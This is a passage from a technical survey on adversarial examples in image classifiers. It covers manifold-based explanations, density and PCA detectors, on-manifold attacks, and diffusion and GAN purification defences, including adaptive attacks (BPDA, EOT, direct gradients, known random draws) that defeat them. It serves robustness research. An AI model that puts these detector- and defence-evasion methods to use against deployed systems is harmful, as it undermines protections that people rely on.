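Each dent in the decision boundary curls around a natural image, so an adversarial image just beyond the dent would tend to get further from its true class if it moved sideways along the manifold. Fawzi et al. and Paiton et al. found that, on average, the boundary curls around the adversarial image instead. These descriptions could both be right, because the dents concern only directions along the manifold, while the average covers all directions.

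### Density in the network's features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the manifold and tried to detect them that way. They did not measure distances between pixels. They used the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, φ(x), where they expected the manifold to have a simpler shape. For an image that the network labels 3, the density score is

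K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over all training images of 3s, and σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. A low score means few real 3s have similar features.

The table shows how often an adversarial image scored lower than its original. Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two ways, either stopping at the first wrong label or continuing well past it.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
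|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| BIM, continued past it | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| CW, L0 | 98.4% | 92.4% |

They combined the score with a measure of how much the network's output varied when they randomly switched off some of its units. The combined detector had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the picture itself is far from the manifold. Random perturbations of the same size also move images off the manifold, but for every attack, most adversarial images scored lower than their noisy counterparts. The score evidently depends on how the network processes the perturbation, and it may also partly reflect closeness to the decision boundary. As BIM altered a few MNIST digits, their density among images of the original class fell and their density among images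 of the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed near the point where the label changed, and an image at that point resembles neither class very well.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested the density score. It detected CW images on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images scored higher than their originals. Feinman and colleagues had found that 92.4% of CW images on CIFAR-10 scored lower.

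Differences in perturbation length probably explain much of this disagreement. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of CW, whose CIFAR-10 perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the closest adversarial image they could find, and in another of their CIFAR-10 tests the average length was 0.17. The two teams also used different networks, which matters because the score depends on the network's features.

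On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty for low density to the attack. It still produced digits that the detector missed, even when each altered digit had to score higher than half of the training images. By this measure, a mislabelled digit can be more typical of its wrong class than many real digits are. The average perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin noticing it.

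*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes larger perturbations as taking an image further off the manifold. This is likely for most directions in pixel space, but the MNIST result shows that a larger perturbation can bring an image closer to the training data in the network's feature space.

### A flat model of the manifold

Principal component analysis approximates the manifold more crudely, as a flat sheet spanned by the few directions in which the training images vary most. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have larger components than natural images along the directions in which the training images vary least.

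Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST but traced it to the images' blank borders. The border pixels are almost always 0, and the last 74 of the 784 directions account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so an attack that slightly brightens the border is easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images.

They also attacked networks that could use only the first directions. Of the simple fully connected networks they trained on MNIST, the hardest to attack used 25 directions, and fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as long as fooling the network that used all 784. It was still easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Adversarial images therefore exist even within this flat sheet. But the sheet also contains many patterns that nobody would recognise as digits, so an image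 can be on it and still be far from natural handwriting.

They also compared whole sets of images instead of single ones, using maximum mean discrepancy, a general statistical test of whether two sets come from the same distribution. The test found no significant difference between natural and CW images, even with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. It may be insensitive to such small perturbations, so this result does not show that the distributions are the same.

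### Errors on the manifold

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) objects to explanations based on leaving the manifold because adversarial images also exist on it. Returning an image to the manifold may therefore not be enough to correct its label. The dimpled manifold model allows for adversarial images on the manifold, since its on-manifold attacks also succeed, but with longer perturbations.

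Salvatore and colleagues cite evidence from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to generate realistic pictures from short codes. An attacker can search among the codes instead of the pixels, so every candidate is a picture the generator can produce. They found that ordinary adversarial images leave the manifold but that others exist on it. They also found that resistance to on-manifold attacks is closely related to accuracy on new images, and that training on such attacks can improve that accuracy.

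One view is that on-manifold adversarial images are much like the images a classifier ordinarily gets wrong. Malinin and Gales call them "natural adversarial attacks" and argue that nobody can avoid them entirely, because every classifier makes some errors on natural images.

With a learned generator, however, some apparent on-manifold errors may be mistakes on unrealistic images that the generator produced, not on natural ones. The true label can also change as an image is altered. A handwritten 7 can gradually become a 1, and some digits in between could be either, although Stutz and colleagues assumed that each class has its own separate manifold.

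### A dataset with a known manifold

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided these problems by generating pictures from a formula. Each picture shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version, 1,200 random numbers define the curve as a sum of 300 sine waves. A program computes 100 points along it, draws them in a 60-by-60-pixel picture, and works out the correct label from the same points. The manifold is exactly the set of pictures that this program can draw. Since each picture depends only on the 100 points, the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, compared with 3,600 for pixel space.

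A network trained on about 66 million of these pictures, none of them repeated, labelled 98.75% of new pictures correctly. The ordinary PGD attack on this network changed a picture's pixels, while the on-manifold PGD attack changed the 1,200 numbers that determine the picture. After each on-manifold attack, the correct label was computed again in case the curve had gained or lost a crossing.

| Test | Accuracy |
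|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| On-manifold attack, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack, L2 length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Same pixel attack, network trained with noise | 92.84% |

The pixel attack caused errors on 87% of the pictures and the on-manifold attack on about 5%. The sizes of the two attacks are not comparable, because one is a distance between pixel values and the other a distance between the numbers that define a curve. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack and reported the one that caused the most errors. Larger attacks caused fewer errors, partly because they changed the correct label more often or turned the curve into an easier one. Larger attacks also searched in larger steps, which may have made the search less precise.

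They also estimated each picture's difficulty from the smallest change to its 1,200 numbers that altered the correct label. About 6% of ordinary pictures were within 0.01875 of such a change, the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the pictures that the network mislabelled without any attack. The errors from the on-manifold attack also tended to be close to such a change, though less so than ordinary mistakes. The pixel attack worked on pictures of any difficulty.

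An adversarial image's distance from the data manifold affects what a nearby point of the true class would mean. An on-manifold error may be close to the original picture, but it is often also close to natural pictures that really belong to the class the network wrongly predicted, and that the network classifies correctly. A pixel attack on an easy picture has no such neighbours, so the nearest natural pictures should all have the true class.

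Kindermans and Staats trained a network on pictures with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08), which they describe as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Errors under the pixel attack fell by 92%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult pictures.

The noise experiment is weaker evidence about the manifold than the on-manifold attack. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, while the attacked images were 0.15 from a clean image, so almost none of the noisy training images were as close to a clean image as the attacked ones. Training with noise may have worked by moving the decision boundary further from every image, which would make the network harder to attack whether or not the attacked images count as part of the manifold. When Kindermans and Staats split the remaining attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect still came from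 the off-manifold part.

On 120-by-120-pixel pictures, the on-manifold attack had even less effect, reducing accuracy from 99.59% to 98.62%, but the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under a pixel attack of length 0.30, which changes each pixel about as much as an attack of length 0.15 does in the smaller pictures. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working as pictures get larger, because the space around the manifold grows so quickly.

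These results do not depend on a learned approximation of the manifold, but they come from an unusually clean task with two classes and almost unlimited data. With 32,758 training pictures, closer to the size of an ordinary dataset, accuracy without an attack was only 89.35%. Errors on natural images would probably be more common on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which are harder tasks with less data.

### The dimension of a class region

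The regions that a network assigns to its classes differ greatly from the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images to which a network gives more than 90% probability for one class, such as "cat". They started from images of random noise, changed the pixels to raise that probability until it passed 90%, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled.

One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ of the pictures along their principal directions:

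(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The first measure ranges from 1, when all the variation is in one direction, to the number of pixel values, when the variation is the same in every direction. The second measure compares each picture's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. It underestimates the dimension when the number of pictures is limited, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

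| | Natural images of one class | Region for one class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network, participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network, neighbour distances | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks, participation ratio | about 10 | about 250 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network, participation ratio | about 20 | over 130,000 of 150,528 |

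The threshold for ImageNet was lower, at 80%. The CLIP experiment measured how well a picture matched a short description, and the matching pictures again varied in most of the available dimensions. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial images exist because each class region fills so much of pixel space that every image is close to all of them. In their tests of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those more robust to attack had class regions that were lower in dimension and further from the random starting pictures. For a few classes in the most robust networks, the pictures began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

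If a network's output changes continuously and it gives an image more than 90% probability for a class, the probability also stays above 90% throughout some small ball around that image. The region where the probability exceeds 90% therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, even for the robust networks. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the sampled images spread out, which depends on how the researchers found them.

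Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. An ordinary network labels noise with high confidence after only a small change, so the sampled pictures remain almost pure noise. A robust network rarely reaches 90% confidence even on natural images, where 60% to 70% is typical. Its samples therefore have to change much more, and this alone could lower their dimension. The difference between the networks thus partly reflects the choice of confidence threshold.

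Salvatore and colleagues also started from natural images and measured how far each image had to move to reach the region for "truck". Across the networks, these distances closely followed the distances from noise and were slightly shorter, so natural images also support their conclusion about distance.

Their geometric model explains the trend better than the size of real perturbations. It represents a class region as an ellipsoid in pixel space and predicts that the average squared distance from a random point is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has as many as pixel space. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly 20 times the average CW perturbation to a random wrong class on CIFAR-10. CW stops before the network becomes confident, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

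A high participation ratio also does not show that the wrong-class region is wide around a particular adversarial image, because the samples vary over much larger distances. If every class region comes close to every natural image, third classes should often be nearby too, which would make a return to the true class less certain after a targeted attack.

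## Moving adversarial images back towards natural images

If an adversarial image is close to a natural image of its true class, moving it towards natural images should restore its correct label. Purification methods try this by making every input image look more natural before an ordinary classifier labels it. These methods therefore test the manifold claim, although the correct label can also return for reasons unrelated to natural images.

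### How the methods choose the move

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces each image with the closest picture that a generator can produce. The generator, taken from a generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a short code z into a picture G(z). Given an altered image x of an 8, the method searches for the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting codes. It then classifies the closest picture it finds.

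The defence was tested with four classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Under FGSM with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy on MNIST was 2% to 33% without the defence and 95.6% to 98.9% with it. Under CW, the defence raised accuracy on MNIST from at most 14.1% to at least 91.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under FGSM with the defence ranged from 62.9% to 89.6%.

When the search ran for too many steps on FGSM images, accuracy fell because the picture it found matched the adversarial image closely enough to reproduce part of the perturbation.

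*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes PixelDefend, a method by Song and colleagues that approximates the most probable picture within a set distance of the input. It uses a model called PixelCNN to estimate how probable a picture is. If the set distance is at least as large as the attack's budget, the original image is one of the candidates. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network and an attack budget of 8 brightness levels.

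In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) repaired adversarial images using structure that a network can learn without labels. They trained a small network on top of the classifier's features to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture, and different outputs for different pictures. Attacks on the classifier also made the outputs for versions of one picture less similar. To repair an image, the method adds a little random noise and then takes 40 gradient steps to make these outputs similar again. It can change each pixel value by up to twice the attack's limit.

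The table shows accuracy under attack before and after the repair. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes FAB and Square. All the networks had adversarial training, and none of the attacks was adapted to the repair.

| Dataset | PGD, no repair | PGD, repair | AutoAttack, no repair | AutoAttack, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.3% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 31.2% | 27.6% | 33.2% |
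| SVHN | 55.7% | 62.4% | 53.6% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet | 28.7% | 31.4% | not tested | not tested |

DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The noisy image is

√α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at an α of about 0.9. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this noise has an L2 length of about 9, five times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8 brightness levels allows. Too little noise would leave the perturbation in place, and too much would destroy the 8.

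Under AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, compared with 89.0% on natural images. On ImageNet with a budget of 4 levels, they reported 40.9% to 44.4%, depending on the classifier.

### Three reasons a label might return

A restored label has at least three possible explanations, and each makes a different prediction:

- The purifier returns the image to the surroundings of the original. The purified image should then be closer to the original than the adversarial image was.
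- The perturbation is so fragile that almost any change removes its effect. Noise or compression should then work about as well as a model of natural images, but only until an attacker plans for them.
- Randomness or hidden gradients weakened the attack, so the attacker failed to find images that survive purification. Accuracy should then fall when the attacker has better gradients or knows the random numbers that the purifier will draw.

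### Comparison with simpler changes

Mao and colleagues compared their repair with random noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For the same loss of accuracy on natural images, their repair gave higher accuracy under attack, so the choice of change to the image matters.

However, a defense can outperform random noise without moving images towards natural images. Hedge Defense uses no model of natural images, but it gained 3.2 percentage points on a TRADES network under PGD, compared with 2.0 points for Mao and colleagues' repair on another TRADES network.

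Their results also suggest that how far an adversarial image lies past the decision boundary affects how easily it can be repaired. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN networks in the table the most, but accuracy after repair was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. Many of the AutoAttack images were probably just past the boundary, because its FAB and Square attacks tend to stop there.

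An attacker who expects a simple change to the image, such as JPEG compression or added noise, can prepare for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on images of web-shop pages. Against an attacker with partial knowledge, accuracy was 40.0% with compression and 39.6% with noise. When the attacker accounted for these changes, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise.

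In the earlier tests, adding plain noise to PGD images with the same budget did not recover their true class, so fragility alone does not explain DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks with better gradients

To attack a purifier and a classifier together, an attacker needs the gradient, which measures how each pixel of the input affects the classifier's output after purification. This gradient is hard to compute when the purifier takes many steps. One workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the purifier normally but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. Often this function returns the image unchanged.

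The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra protection. Each pixel of the adversarial image was within 8 levels of the original, yet PixelDefend's search for a more probable image usually ended at one that the network still mislabelled.

Defense-GAN's results suggest that its attackers also had poor gradients. Samangouei and colleagues tested attackers who could see only the classifier's labels and made their images on a substitute network. These attackers reduced accuracy on MNIST to between 88.4% and 93.6%. Attackers with full knowledge and the same budget reduced it only to between 95.6% and 98.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was between 37.2% and 58.6% against the label-only attackers and between 62.9% and 89.6% against those with full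 knowledge. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the gradients through the search were probably of little use.

Nie and colleagues later tested a similar search for the closest GAN output with a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces. Under BPDA combined with EOT, accuracy was 10.8% with the search and 75.0% with a network that computed the code directly. This fits the earlier finding that a very close match can reproduce the perturbation.

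Computing the gradient through DiffPure's many denoising steps in the ordinary way takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned this method because the gradient's accuracy depends on a numerical solver. They used fewer denoising steps to remove the same amount of noise, and computed the gradient through them directly. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the new gradients.

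The next table compares BPDA with the strongest attack that used direct gradients. ADP and GDMP are also diffusion-type purifiers, but DISCO is not.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy, BPDA | CIFAR-10 accuracy, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure for DiffPure, 45.8%, compared with 71.3% in the original paper. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, still follows Lee and Kim's evaluation approach. The original figures of about 70% are therefore out of date, and about 46% is a better estimate for an attacker who doesn't know the random draws.

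DiffPure was much more robust to small perturbations. Its accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack was 79.5% with an L2 budget of 0.5. That budget is larger than the average CW perturbation on CIFAR-10, which suggests that minimally perturbed adversarial images rarely remain adversarial after purification.

*Keep It Real* (2025) also illustrates how much measured robustness depends on the gradients an attack uses. In a limited test of a diffusion purifier, accuracy was 69% under an attack that used approximate gradients from another network. Under a PGD attack that required more computation, an average of 28.1% of the initially correct images kept the right label, with an estimated 14.1% in the worst case.

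Mao and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to fool the classifier while preserving the agreement between altered versions of the image. This reduced the benefit of the repair but also weakened the attack on the classifier, so they concluded that an attacker should ignore the repair. However, in the tests by Croce and colleagues described earlier, a repair of this kind scored one point below the network alone.

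### How much protection comes from randomness

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so the noise applied to an adversarial image differs from the noise the attacker prepared it against. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, even though they still added random noise first.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, separated the effects of adding noise and removing it. They compared DDPM, a diffusion method that uses random numbers in both stages, with DDIM, which uses them only to add noise. When the attacker knew the added noise, DDIM lost almost all its protection, while DDPM kept much of its protection until the attacker also knew the random numbers used in denoising. If the added noise protected the image by washing out the perturbation,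 revealing that noise should have affected both methods similarly.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured the size of this effect by using the same random draws during the attack and the test. The table shows the results for DDPM with PGD on CIFAR-10 and for a guided diffusion model with BPDA on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Natural images | Attack, draws unknown | Attack with EOT, draws unknown | Attack, draws known |
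|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Randomness accounts for about two thirds of the 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or roughly half if we start from Lee and Kim's 46.8%. Liu and Wei also cite the 2024 study's figure of 16.8% when the random draws are known.

The ImageNet figures are probably too high because they come from BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that diffusion purifiers change even natural images considerably, so BPDA gets poor gradients by treating the purifiers as if they left the image unchanged. Nie and colleagues reported about 41% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, well below the 59.0% in the table.

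Most attackers won't know the random draws, although Liu and colleagues point out that someone who knows the seed would. The 23.7% is therefore best read as the protection that remains without randomness, not the accuracy a user should expect.

Attacks aimed at one set of random draws transfer poorly to another. When Liu and Wei tested such attacks against a new set of draws on CIFAR-10, the network still labelled 77.4% of the images correctly. The perturbations found for two sets of draws were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.08. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the cosine with the best perturbation for the actual draws rose to only 0.17.

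Their explanation is close to the flat-boundary model. Among perturbations of the same length, only those that point far enough in an adversarial direction cause an error. They tested this without a purifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, interpolating from random perturbations towards the attack's direction while keeping the length fixed. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the interpolation.

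Liu and Wei conclude that adversarial regions are large and continuous, and that small random noise rarely moves an image out of them. This conclusion fits the earlier noise tests on PGD images, but not those on CW images.

### Distance from the original

Liu and Wei also measured whether purification brings an adversarial image closer to its original. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and compared the L2 distance to the original before and after purification. They also used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The "denoising only" method skips the step that adds noise.

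| Purifier | Distance before | Distance after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 | 3.64 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Denoising only | 1.15 | 3.08 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 | 2.81 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

The purified images were about three times as far from their originals as the adversarial images were. Distances also grew on ImageNet, under other attacks and with random perturbations. These results rule out the simplest version of the first explanation, that the purifier removes the perturbation and leaves something close to the original picture.

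The theory behind DiffPure does not imply that purification moves an adversarial image closer to the original. Nie and colleagues showed that the distance from the purified image to the original is at most the length of the attack's perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. They also proved that adding noise makes the distributions of natural and adversarial images more alike, but this result concerns whole sets of images and does not show that any one image returns to its original.

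In a looser sense, the purified image does stay near its original. If the ratio of about 13 that Roth and colleagues measured holds here, the nearest other image in the dataset is about 14 away from the adversarial image and at least 9 away from the purified one. The original is 3.64 away from the purified image, so it would still be the closest natural image in the dataset.

An image can move further from its original and still return to its true class, because the effect of a displacement depends on its direction as well as its length. The attack's displacement of 1.08 lies entirely along the attack's direction. If the displacement of 3.64 pointed in a random direction, only about 0.07 of it would typically lie along the attack's direction. Purification does not move images in purely random directions, so this comparison is only illustrative.

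Purification made the images, as a group, more like natural images as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of images. But a better FID did not consistently come with higher accuracy under attack, so looking natural does not by itself explain which purifiers work best.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a similar conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes in different parts of an image. The purifiers weakened or redirected a perturbation more often than they reversed it.

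Mao and colleagues' repair moved adversarial images back towards the originals in the network's features, not in pixel space, reducing the average feature distance by about 10%. This average included only images that had returned to their original class, which would tend to have features closer to the original anyway.

### Why some protection remains without randomness

The purifier moves the original 8 and the altered 8 to nearly the same place when its random draws are fixed. Liu and Wei made many altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image, each about 1.0 from the original, and purified them. The outputs were about 0.24 from their centre when every run used the same draws, and about 3.28 from it when each run used new ones.

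The compression rate is the distance between two images after purification divided by the distance between them before it. A rate of 0.25 means purification leaves a quarter of the distance. The table gives the average rate for small random changes and the accuracy under PGD with known draws.

| Noise steps | DDPM: compression rate | DDPM: accuracy | Denoising only: compression rate | Denoising only: accuracy |
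|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% |

The denoising-only method gave better protection at every setting, even though it added no noise. This is further evidence that something other than the added noise removes the perturbation. Liu and Wei calculated that adding noise shrinks differences by only about 10% on CIFAR-10, so most of the shrinking comes from denoising.

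They could predict the accuracy fairly well without attacking the purifier. They estimated how large a perturbation the classifier could tolerate around each purified natural image, and compared this with the part of the attack that should remain after compression. For 100 noise steps, they predicted an accuracy of 26.0% for DDPM (measured: 23.7%), 40.9% for denoising only (measured: 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured: 10.9%).

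The data manifold comes in because the purifier does not compress every direction equally. Liu and Wei first analysed a simple case in which the images follow a Gaussian distribution. A denoising step of size h multiplies a difference along a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.01, 99% of the difference remains in a direction with variance 1, but only half remains in a direction with variance 0.02. Natural images vary little in directions that leave the manifold, so differences in those directions shrink quickly.

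Liu and Wei found similar behavior in real diffusion models when they followed a random change through the denoising steps. The change shrank quickly at first, then more slowly as more of what remained lay along the manifold. Purification thus supports a limited form of the manifold claim, that much of an ordinary perturbation points away from natural images and removing that part often restores the label. It offers little protection against the on-manifold errors described earlier, because a perturbation along the manifold would mostly survive.
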